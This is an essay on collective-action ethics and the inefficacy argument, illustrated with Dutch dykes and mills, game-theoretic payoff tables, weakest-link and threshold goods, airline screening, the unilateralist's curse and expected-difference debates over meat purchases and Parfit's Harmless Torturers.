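# Individual obligations to restrain action when safety is a collective good

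## Why safety that depends on many actors makes individual duty hard to explain

Flood protection, clean air and a stable climate are kinds of safety that depend on what many people, firms and governments do. Each contributor can often say, with some justification, that the result would be much the same without its own effort. Economists and political theorists ask why anyone makes the effort at all, while moral philosophers ask whether anyone has a duty to make it and what that duty could rest on.

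Dutch sea dykes, which people began building about a thousand years ago, are an old example. *Sustainability of Dutch Water Boards* (Dolfing and Snellen, 1999) describes the early arrangement. Farmers whose land bordered on a proposed dyke agreed to build and maintain it, each looking after a share. The agreement fixed the dyke's place, height and width and listed the households that owed work. The dyke protected everyone behind it, including farmers further inland who at first owed nothing. A farmer who let his stretch decay saved labour and materials, and might do so for some years without consequences. But *From disaster to sustainability* (2014) attributes the great floods of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries in the south-west of the country mainly to poor upkeep of the dykes.

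An *actor* is whoever chooses whether to take a precaution, which is a farmer in this case but could be a firm or a state. A *precaution* is a step that burdens the actor but lowers a risk to others, such as raising a stretch of dyke. Not acting can also be a precaution. Dutch windmills pumped water from the polders (low land behind dykes) into shared outlets, and too much pumping at once could burst the dykes, so a miller took a precaution when he left his mill idle at high water.

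A *collective good* is a benefit that many actors' conduct produces and from which the group cannot easily exclude anyone. Flood protection is a good example, because the water boards, the local bodies that came to manage dykes and drainage, could not withhold it from a farmer who shirked. Expelling him would only have left his neighbours to do his share of the work. Someone who enjoys a collective good that others provide, without contributing his own share, is *free riding*. If nobody maintains the dyke, nobody is free riding, because there is no protection to enjoy, though the same temptation to shirk produced this result.

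A *collective scheme* is a law, treaty, agreement or settled practice that assigns each actor a part and gives some assurance that the others will do theirs. The farmers' agreement was a simple example. Towards the end of the Middle Ages the communities handed the larger dykes to the water boards, and from then on each farmer paid a fee and officials did the work. A separate scheme for the mills followed in the early seventeenth century. When the water at one designated mill reached a critical level, all the mills had to stop until it fell. The boards also banned pumping at night, when cheating was hard to detect.

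### The inefficacy argument

Without a scheme of this kind, a miller looking at a full outlet can reason that the water will be dangerously high whether or not his own mill turns. His reasoning is an instance of the *inefficacy argument*, which runs as follows:

1. If enough actors held back, they would prevent the harm or make it smaller.
2. No single act of holding back changes the outcome.
3. No one has a duty to perform a costly act that changes nothing for the better.
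4. So no one has a duty to hold back.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is included because it makes the conclusion disturbing. The harm is avoidable, yet every actor who could help avoid it has the same excuse.

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in the desert are suffering from painful thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared evenly among the men. All the pints together would relieve the men, but one pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint, a single drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel. Even donors who would gladly give a pint that helped might wonder what giving this one would achieve.

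If the argument works, how much it proves depends on how one reads its conclusion. Soon (2021), in *An intrapersonal, intertemporal solution to an interpersonal dilemma*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, nobody has to hold back, although doing so may still be admirable. On the strong version, there is no moral reason to hold back at all. The strong version is harder to accept, since it makes the person who pours in a pint seem confused rather than generous. Soon also points out that the argument applies more widely than some of its users would like. A familiar position on climate change is that private driving habits do not matter and that the real duty is to press governments for regulation. But one citizen's campaigning is also very unlikely to change the climate, and it has its own burdens. Anyone who rejects a duty to drive less because it has no effect therefore needs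 some other ground for the duty to campaign.

Few people dispute premise 1 in the cases at issue, because it is part of what makes them hard. Where it is false, a person might still have reasons to keep clear of the harm, but not reasons to help prevent it. Nefsky's examples are a machine that will fill the water cart whatever the donors do, and a climate certain to collapse whatever anyone emits. Nefsky also places here Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can take a job in weapons research that someone else will take if he declines. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) instead groups George's case with the other inefficacy cases, since the research goes on whichever chemist does it. The disagreement is partly about who belongs to the group that could prevent the outcome. The outcome looks inevitable if the rival chemist's choice is treated as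 fixed, and avoidable if both chemists are counted among those who could refuse.

Those who reject premise 2 hold that single acts do matter, at least sometimes. Venkatesh shows that some versions of the premise rest on plain mistakes. My act may make a problem less severe even if it can't end it. An effect that is tiny next to global poverty may be very large for the one child who gets an education. Peter Singer, Shelly Kagan and other consequentialists, who judge acts by the difference they make to outcomes, offer a more ambitious reply. They argue that an act which will probably change nothing may have a small chance of setting off a large change, and that this chance is enough to count for or against it.

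Other philosophers grant premise 2 but reject premise 3. They argue that an actor can have a duty to hold back for reasons that don't depend on the outcome, such as fairness to those who do contribute or the wrong of taking part in a group that does harm. Nefsky doubts that such reasons hold unless the act can be shown to be useful. She proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, which would also undercut premise 3. Still others accept the conclusion about holding back alone, but argue that actors have a duty to work for a collective scheme under which holding back would achieve something.

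The conclusion seems right in some cases. Suppose that everyone else is set on causing the harm and certain to succeed. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the one remaining actor may then skip the useless gesture, and that the others are at fault. On this view, a moral theory has a problem only when everyone follows it successfully and they still produce the harm together. This makes the objection narrower than it first appears, but it still applies to the thirsty men. If the theory excuses each of ten thousand donors, all of them can keep their pints, act rightly by its standards, and leave the men to suffer.

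### Why anyone would contribute, and why anyone ought to

The older literature on collective goods is mostly about a different difficulty. David Hume described it in 1739–40 using another drainage project, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, since each looks for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". Olson (1965) built a general theory on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action*. People who share an interest often do not find it in their individual interest to help pursue it, and the difficulty grows with the size of the group. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968) applies the problem to a shared resource, such as a pasture, which people exhaust when everyone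 may use it without restriction.

Olson and Hardin asked why a self-interested actor *would* contribute. One kind of answer is to change the actor's incentives. The water boards needed regular inspection and penalties larger than the gain from breaking the rules. Olson suggested giving contributors private benefits, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. People are also less calculating than the theory assumes. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that far less free riding occurs than traditional theory predicts.

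None of this settles whether anyone *ought* to contribute. A fine gives a farmer a motive to mend his dyke, but it does not show that he was doing wrong before the fine existed. In one respect, the moral question is hardest when nobody contributes. When most farmers do their part, they can complain that the shirker claims a privilege he relies on them not to take, but when nobody does, nobody is in a position to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes the odd implication that a group could bring a catastrophe on itself without any member having done wrong. It adds that this is less likely in real cases, which tend to unfold slowly, so that a later generation inherits the exhausted resource and can complain that earlier ones took more than their share.

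### Two games

Game theory helps distinguish cases where self-interest is the obstacle from cases where the problem is lack of trust. Suppose two mill owners pump into the same outlet. If one rests a mill at high water, that owner loses 3 to wet fields, but each of the two owners avoids 2 in flood damage. In the table, the first number in each cell is the owner's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

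| | Neighbour rests mill | Neighbour pumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner rests mill** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Owner pumps** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the neighbour rests his mill, the owner gets 2 by pumping and 1 by resting. If the neighbour pumps, the owner gets 0 by pumping and −1 by resting. Pumping is better for the owner either way, and the same is true for the neighbour, so both pump and get 0 when they could have had 1 each by resting. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the story behind the name, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both confess than when both stay silent.

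Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, imagined a low island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea wall, so everyone's safety depends on its lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a two-person payoff table for such goods, in which each party gains 2 only if both contribute, and contributing costs 1.

| | Neighbour repairs | Neighbour neglects |
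|---|---|---|
| **Owner repairs** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Owner neglects** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an *assurance game*, in which each actor prefers to do his part if the other does, and not otherwise. It differs from the mills only in what an actor gets by doing nothing while the other does his part. He gets 2 at the outlet but 0 on the dyke, where the sea comes in through his own gap, so he has nothing to gain by free riding.

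Let *p* be the probability that the neighbour does his part. Doing one's own part is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, in both games, while doing nothing is worth 2*p* at the outlet and 0 on the dyke. The mill owner who rests his mill is therefore worse off by 1 whatever he believes about his neighbour. The dyke owner does better by making repairs if he thinks his neighbour is more likely than not to do the same. Restraint has the same payoffs in both games, so the difference comes entirely from the value of doing nothing.

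The two cases need different collective schemes. On the dyke, it may be enough to reassure people, for instance through a public agreement or a public inspection. At the outlet, reassurance achieves nothing, so the scheme has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine above 1 for pumping at high water. Brooks cautions that on a square island with two owners, one of them can wall in his own half completely by building three lengths of wall instead of two, and then he no longer depends on his neighbour. The assurance game therefore describes only dangers that nobody can shut out alone.

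"Foolish" in this analysis means bad for the actor's own payoff. The mill owner who rests his mill alone loses 1 but spares his neighbour 2, so anyone who gives the neighbour's losses the same weight as his own has a good reason to do it. With two players, a little concern for others is enough to get out of the dilemma. If ten thousand mills share the outlet, one idle mill lowers the water by too little to measure. The owner still loses by resting his mill, but it is no longer clear that he spares anyone else a loss. The self-interested problem then becomes a moral one, because concern for others does not obviously give him a reason to rest his mill when he cannot say whom he would be helping.

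### Persons, firms and states

The actor in these arguments may be a person, a firm or a state, and the difference sometimes matters. Premise 2 is most believable for one household among millions. A company that owns half the mills on an outlet may visibly lower the water by itself, and a state with a large share of the world's emissions may also make a noticeable difference alone. The inefficacy argument can therefore fail on factual grounds for actors of this size. An actor with much at stake and few fellow contributors may also serve its own interests best by contributing, as Hume's two neighbours did.

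But large actors can be replaced too. Venkatesh takes an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who studied the global clothing industry. A manufacturer that improved its workers' conditions would lose business to a harsher rival, as would a multinational that paid its suppliers more. Such a firm can change the industry rather little, even if it changes a great deal about its own practices.

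Whether there is a collective action problem can depend on which actors are considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, climate change is a free rider problem between nations, which last for centuries and will all end up worse off than if they had all cut their emissions. It seems not to be one between individuals, because the old and rich who emit today leave most of the harm to the young and to the poor of the future, and are not themselves worse off for having failed to cooperate. No agreement among these emitters would benefit them all, so an argument that they should restrain themselves has to appeal to what they owe other people.

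## How separate precautions combine into shared safety

The inefficacy argument assumes that no single act of holding back changes the outcome. Whether this is true varies between kinds of safety, and often depends on the *aggregation function*, the rule by which separate precautions combine into a level of safety. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that a community may instead get only the smallest contribution, as when the lowest stretch of an island's sea wall determines how well everyone is protected, or only the largest, as when any one person's effort might secure a single prize that everyone needs. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls the three rules *total effort*, *weakest link* and *best shot*, and applies them to computer systems that many programmers and administrators keep running.

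### One more unit of dyke

Suppose five farmers have put 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 units of work into protecting their village from the sea. Under total effort, they all piled earth onto the same wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. Under weakest link, each built one stretch of the wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under best shot, each built a complete wall, one behind another, and only the tallest counts. Now one farmer adds one more unit.

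| | Protection now | One unit added to a 4 | One unit added to the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effort** | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| **Weakest link** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Best shot** | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Under total effort, the extra unit helps equally whoever adds it, though with thousands of farmers it would be a very small part of the whole. Under weakest link, a farmer already at 4 wastes his labour by adding more, while one more unit from the farmer at 2 can raise everyone's protection by half. Under best shot, the farmer at 2 would have to add three units to make any difference.

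The weakest-link case changes if two farmers stand at 2. Either can then truthfully say that one more unit from him alone would achieve nothing, although one more from each would raise the whole village to 3. So the inefficacy argument can apply even to the actors whose neglect is the problem, provided at least two are equally neglectful.

Few real cases fit these rules exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats weakest link and best shot as the ends of a range that also contains "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. With a weaker-link good, the low contributions matter most, but the others still have some effect.

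The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, collective goods that benefit people in every country, in a similar way. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes some of his examples. A single state could divert an asteroid, though leaders would prefer that another capable state paid for it. Eradicating polio requires cooperation from every country. Slowing climate change requires cooperation from most of the large emitters, but not from Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter much.

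Barrett's classification also includes "mutual restraint" goods, which states supply by not doing something. An AI Impacts (2016) essay on AI safety as a public good reproduces a table that gives the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing as examples. Such goods need no financing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce. "Mutual restraint" describes what each state contributes, but not how the contributions combine. If each nuclear test adds its own fallout, abstaining from tests works like total effort. The taboo on using nuclear weapons may be closer to weakest link, since one use could end it.

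### Thresholds

Sometimes contributions add up but provide no protection until the total reaches a threshold. If the village wall needs 19 units of work to hold and has 18, the next unit is *pivotal* because it brings the total to the threshold. If the wall needed 25 units, or only 15, that same unit would not affect whether the wall holds.

Vaccination is a familiar case. Let R0 be the number of people whom one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and people mix at random, that number falls to R0(1 − *v*). An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which happens once *v* exceeds the *herd-immunity threshold*, 1 − 1/R0. The threshold is 75% for a disease with an R0 of 4 and 90% for an R0 of 10.

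In a town of 10,000 people, with an R0 of 4 and a perfect vaccine, outbreaks can no longer sustain themselves once 7,500 people are vaccinated. Any one resident can object that their vaccination is very unlikely to be the one that crosses this threshold, but each vaccination below it still lowers the number of people a case goes on to infect, and so tends to make outbreaks smaller. In this respect vaccination is more like total effort than the word "threshold" suggests.

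### Independent risks

In other cases any one of several actors could cause the same disaster by accident. Think of ten laboratories that work on a dangerous virus. If laboratory *i* causes a disaster with probability *p*ᵢ, and the accidents are independent of one another, the probability that there is no disaster is the product

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If ten laboratories each run an independent 2% risk, the chance that all of them stay safe is about 81.7%. If one laboratory halves its risk to 1%, that chance rises to about 82.5%, a gain of 0.83 percentage points. If the other nine are careless and run a 20% risk each, the same reduction raises the chance from about 13.2% to 13.3%, a gain of only 0.13 points.

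A laboratory's precaution raises the probability of avoiding a disaster by the reduction in that laboratory's own risk multiplied by the probability that no other laboratory causes one. This is because the precaution makes a difference only if all the others avoid an accident. The more careless the others are, the smaller this benefit, but the precaution still helps even when another laboratory will probably cause a disaster anyway. It has no effect only if that disaster is certain.

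Under the product rule, shared safety resembles a weaker-link good. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 2% risk and a tenth has a 20% risk. Cutting the tenth laboratory's risk by one percentage point raises shared safety by 0.83 points, while the same cut at one of the other nine raises it by 0.68 points. A given reduction in risk therefore helps most at the worst laboratory, but reductions at the others also help.

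The result depends on two assumptions. One is that a second disaster would add nothing to the damage from the first. If each accident did separate damage, a laboratory that cut its risk by one percentage point would reduce the expected damage by the same amount however careless the others were. The other is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a single storm tests ten dykes at once, and that each gives way only if the water rises above it. Any storm that tops a high dyke also tops a lower one, so the risk of a flood is the risk at the lowest dyke. If each dyke has a 2% risk, the total risk is 2%, rather than the 18% it would be if they failed independently, and one farmer who builds higher does not reduce it. When failures have a common cause of this kind, the weakest-link rule replaces the product rule.

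### Who free rides

So far each actor's effort has been fixed. Varian models how much effort self-interested actors choose when they all decide at once. Each unit of effort has a cost *c*ᵢ to actor *i*, who gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. More effort makes success more likely, but each further unit helps less than the one before. Each actor therefore has a target level of effort, beyond which another unit is not worth its cost. The target rises with the ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. If the actors instead choose in turn, the first can sometimes leave the work to the other.

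When safety depends on total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. The others free ride because that work already exceeds the total each of them would aim for. The result is always less effort than would be best for the group, since the one who works ignores what the others gain. The work can also fall to someone who doesn't do it most cheaply. Suppose a landowner would gain 9 from a sound wall and pays 3 for each unit of work, a ratio of 3, while his neighbour would gain 2 and pays 1, a ratio of 2. The landowner builds the wall alone, although the neighbour could have built it at a third of the cost.

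In the best-shot case, if two actors are much alike, either may leave the job to the other, because replacing a good wall with a slightly better one means paying for a whole new wall. Varian's treatment of this case as equivalent, with the actor who has the highest ratio again doing everything, is therefore a little too strong.

In the weakest-link case, as with the two dyke owners, nobody gains by free riding. Each matches the others' effort up to his own target. Any common level from zero to the lowest target is then stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Varian expects the actors to settle on the highest of these levels, which they all prefer. If they do, the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets everyone's level of safety.

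The effect of group size depends on whether the members differ. When safety depends on total effort, a group of identical members makes the same total effort as it grows. The best level for the group rises because more people benefit, so the shortfall widens. When safety depends on the weakest link, identical members can reach the best level for the group whatever its size. If some members find effort easier than others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very easy, which raises safety under total effort, and someone who finds it very hard, which lowers safety under weakest link. Varian concludes that systems become more reliable with size in the total-effort case and less reliable in the weakest-link case.

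In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute under all three rules and found free riding least common under weakest link and most common under best shot, as theory predicts. Hirshleifer had earlier used the same idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, its situation is close to weakest link, so doing one's duty is also in one's own interest.

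### Interdependent security

An actor's safety may also depend on risks that other actors pass on. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Terrorists had checked in a bag containing the bomb with another airline in Malta, and the bag reached the Pan Am plane in London by way of Frankfurt without anyone inspecting it at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the incentives that such transfers create.

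In their example, an airline that does not screen its bags has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. Neither airline can check the bags that the other transfers to it. The table gives each airline's expected cost.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
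|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it costs 185 and saves an expected loss of 200. If the other does not, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway, so screening one's own bags saves only 180, less than it costs. The logic of independent risks thus also applies to each airline's own interests. The result is an assurance game, in which both airlines screen or neither does.

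An airline that screens alone loses 5 but saves the other airline 80. As with the two mills, a little concern for others is therefore enough to make screening worthwhile.

In larger groups the incentive to take precautions may almost vanish. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a computer virus can spread from one machine to all the others. If each of 49 unprotected computers has a 10% chance of infecting yours, protecting your machine against outside attack is worth less than 1% of what it would be worth if the machine stood alone.

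One actor's decision can sometimes change everyone else's, an effect Kunreuther and Heal call *tipping*. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later and more general paper, gives an example with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 would each pay 85 for screening, and airline 3 would pay 200. Airline 3 is also the most dangerous to the others, with a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of them. If no other airline screens, screening is worth only 63 to airline 1 or 2, so neither screens. Once airline 3 screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both start.

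If airline 3 takes the others' choices as fixed, it has no reason to start screening. Screening is worth 162 to it and costs 200, so it would lose 38. But if it foresees that the others will follow, its expected cost falls from 352 to 200. The other two gain even more, because their expected costs fall from 433 to 85, and they could profitably pay airline 3 to start.

Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can tip everyone else into taking precautions a *minimum critical coalition*. If each actor's risk falls evenly on the others, this group consists of those who impose the largest risks. A regulator could then save money by persuading or subsidising only them. The inefficacy argument is weakest for these actors, because their precautions both lower the risk directly and lead others to take precautions.

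Tipping can occur only when one actor's precautions make precautions more worthwhile for the others. A fully effective vaccine has the opposite effect. It protects those who take it whatever others do, and each person who takes it makes infection less likely for everyone else, which makes the vaccine less useful to them. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping cannot occur in this case. Some people get vaccinated while others rely on them, even if they all face the same risks and costs.

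### The unilateralist's curse

Disasters can happen even when everyone involved is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing a hazardous discovery or releasing particles to cool the climate. Each actor judges the step independently and takes it if it seems to do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, one actor's misjudgment is enough to cause the harm.

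If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten actors and a 5% chance of error each, that is about 40%. This can happen even when nobody is reckless or biased and the group judges the step correctly on average, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If all ten actors relied on the same evidence, they would tend to be wrong together, and the probability would fall towards 5%.

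Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, an actor who thinks a step worthwhile should ask how good it would look assuming everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of their model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, the actors do best if they act only when their estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 with two actors, or 1 with four.

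Their *principle of conformity* generalises this advice. Someone who acts for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. Actors can do this by pooling their information, by adjusting their own estimates as the careful bidder does, or by deferring to the group. Deferring may mean obeying a law, holding a majority vote, or guessing how a vote would go if one is impossible. An actor can defer while still believing that the group is mistaken. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced agreed guidelines.

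The principle gives an actor a reason for restraint based on the actor's own fallibility, regardless of how large the effect is or what others deserve. But it does not always favour holding back. The same bias arises when any one actor can block something useful, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. There the most pessimistic member decides, and the principle counts against refusing alone.

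The main objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who acted against the judgment of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed a majority vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is far from clear whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this as a concession that the historical record does not support them.

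Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the vote in Ellsberg's case could have included the public, many of whom might have wanted the papers released. More importantly, they argue that the curse is only one influence on how often people act alone. In the past, deference to authority may have held people back so strongly that the curse brought them nearer to the right level. This answers the objection that history refutes the principle, but it also narrows the principle considerably. An actor has to judge whether its own field has too much independent action or too little, because conforming would make matters worse in a field that already discourages dissent. Bostrom and colleagues think that science has moved the other way since the Enlightenment, because it now rewards originality and being first.

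## The expected effect of one actor's precaution

A farmer adding earth to a wall that holds only above a certain height can seldom tell whether his work will make the difference. According to the consequentialist reply to the inefficacy argument, he doesn't need to know, because a small chance of preventing a great harm is reason enough to act. Derek Parfit reasoned this way about voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but the result may matter to millions of people, and a large enough benefit can make up for the small chance.

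What matters on this view is the *expected difference* an act makes. To find it, take each possible case, multiply the change the act would make in that case by the case's probability, and add up the results. With a single threshold, only the case in which the act is pivotal contributes anything, so

expected difference = probability of being pivotal × harm prevented.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that this calculation solves every problem of the kind. His main example is a shopper who wonders whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher does not react to single sales, but each time he has sold 25 chickens he orders another crate of 25. A purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, which comes to one chicken on average. The average is the same for any crate size. If the butcher orders in lots of 144, the chance falls to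 1 in 144 and the harm rises to 144 chickens. The shopper can therefore know the expected difference without knowing the butcher's habits, and should not buy if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, as Kagan assumes it does.

Kagan points out that whether a customer's purchase does harm depends on whether the day's total is a multiple of 25, not on whether that customer takes the 25th or 50th chicken. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two had any one of them stayed at home. This includes the 50th buyer, because the next customer would have set off the same order. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by not buying. A shopper with no special information should put the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 at 1 in 25. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 others would buy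 could add a 67th purchase without harming any chicken. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to that purchase, unless it influences other people.

### A thousand actors

Suppose 1,000 actors can each take a precaution. If at least 700 do, they prevent a harm of 1,000 units. Otherwise, the whole harm occurs. An actor is pivotal if exactly 699 of the other 999 take the precaution.

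An actor who has no idea what the others will do might consider it equally likely that any number of them, from 0 to 999, will take the precaution. The actor's chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 1,000, so taking the precaution reduces expected harm by 1 unit. This equals the average share per actor, since a thousand actors can together prevent 1,000 units of harm. Someone who gives others' losses the same weight as their own should take the precaution if it burdens them by less than 1 unit.

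Better information can greatly change the answer. Suppose the actor knows that each of the others has an independent 70% chance of holding back. The number who do so will then usually be within about 30 of 699. With a threshold of 700, the chance of being pivotal is about 2.75%, and the precaution is worth about 27.5 units. With a threshold of 500, the others will almost certainly prevent the harm by themselves. The chance that exactly 499 of them hold back is below 1 in 10^39, so one more precaution is worth practically nothing.

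But nobody knows other people's conduct that precisely. In a group of a thousand, chance variations in individual conduct mostly cancel out, so the total is uncertain mainly because the 70% is itself uncertain. The table gives the expected difference in units when the actor thinks the probability could be anywhere in a range.

| Belief about the other 999 | Threshold 700 | Threshold 500 |
|---|---|---|
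| Each holds back with probability 70% | 27.5 | almost 0 |
| The probability is between 60% and 80% | 5 | almost 0 |
| The probability is between 40% and 100% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every number of others is equally likely | 1 | 1 |

As the range widens, the chances spread out and the expected difference moves back towards the average share. This is because, whatever number of others hold back, the actor is pivotal at exactly one of the thousand possible thresholds. The chances of being pivotal at each threshold therefore add up to 1, and the expected difference averages 1 unit per threshold whatever the actor believes. Information changes only how the expected difference is distributed across the thresholds. An actor who is sure of the 70% but thinks every threshold equally likely also has an expected difference of 1 unit. The expected difference falls to almost nothing only if the actor has evidence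 that the others' total will end up far from the threshold.

Larger actors are more likely to decide the outcome. If a firm controls 50 of the thousand precautions and has no idea what the other 950 actors will do, it has about a 5% chance of deciding whether the total reaches 700. Its restraint is then worth about 53 units, slightly more than its share.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that actors often do have evidence of this kind. He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. For years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 because they cost little, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could therefore lead him to print 5,000 more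 shirts, but the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000 for the expected increase to be one shirt. Anyone who knows Richard's sales record can see that the chance is far smaller. The customer is in the same position as the actor who knows that about 700 others will hold back when only 500 need to.

Budolfson believes that the meat trade works in much the same way. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and similar slack at every stage absorbs a single purchase before it can affect a farm. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable. He also doubts that a purchase that wasn't absorbed would have the effect Kagan's calculation requires. If it raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly breed more of them, because herd size depends mainly on land, feed and capital.

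Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, which makes crossing one less likely but more serious. Buffers weaken the case for restraint only if the actor knows roughly where the thresholds now are. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's customer knows this, but ordinary shoppers do not, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could work it out for long-run production. As for prices, lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to invest next year and may discourage newcomers. Hedden adds that the expected effect of buying a chicken can be smaller than the average effect and still count decisively against buying it. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, an expected increase of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to outweigh the pleasure of eating one. Alastair Norcross,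 whose earlier version of the argument Budolfson also attacks, likewise holds that quite different figures would still support giving up meat.

Hedden admits that an actor who knows neither the threshold nor the level of demand may still know that the two are far apart, and so be confident of making no difference, if whoever runs the system keeps them apart on purpose. He thinks this unlikely in a market with many independent producers, which seems right for chickens but less obviously right for safety, where people deliberately build in margins. If a water board raises its dyke well above the highest expected flood, one missing barrow of earth is very unlikely to matter. Voters, too, often know from polls roughly how far an election is from a tie. On Hedden's view, a consequentialist may stay at home when a landslide is expected, but perhaps not when the race is close, the stakes are huge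 and one candidate is clearly better.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a related reply in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). Buffers can make someone confident of being far from a threshold only if other people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict. When a movement is urging people to change, someone persuaded by its arguments should be quite unsure how many others will change too. Chappell considers this open to reasonable dispute, and it will differ from case to case.

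*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) proposes that five mistakes explain why people believe in harms to which no individual contributes. The "rounding to zero fallacy" is to treat a tiny chance as no chance. The "chunky fallacy" is to hold that a system responds to large changes but not to small ones, although enough small changes make a large one. The "first-increment fallacy" is to generalise from the first contribution, which may be the least harmful. The other two, "verbal vagueness" and "fluctuation", concern harms with blurred boundaries.

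Part of Budolfson's case looks like the chunky fallacy. He argues that switching off the lights at home saves essentially no power at the plant, partly because the change disappears in rounding when the supplier adds up its meters. If the supplier rounds total demand to the nearest thousand units and a household saves one unit, the rounded figure usually stays the same, but about one time in a thousand it falls by a thousand. Rounding alone therefore doesn't change the expected saving.

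The T-shirt case is different because Budolfson accepts that a large enough increase in sales would matter, and he multiplies the small chance of an effect by its size. The result is small because the evidence puts the threshold far away. So he is right that no argument can guarantee in advance that one act's expected difference equals its average share. But Hedden has the better case on whether actors usually know enough to put the expected difference much lower than that share, at least for large and changeable systems that nobody fully understands.

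### The Harmless Torturers

This expected-effect reasoning assumes that some act is pivotal. Parfit invented a case in which apparently none is. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each, and each caused his victim severe pain. Now each presses a button that slightly raises the current in the machines attached to all thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, but when all the torturers press theirs, the victims suffer as badly as before. Parfit thought that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did when each had his own victim. Yet if no single button affects how anyone feels, each torturer's chance of being pivotal seems to be zero, and so does the expected harm of his act.

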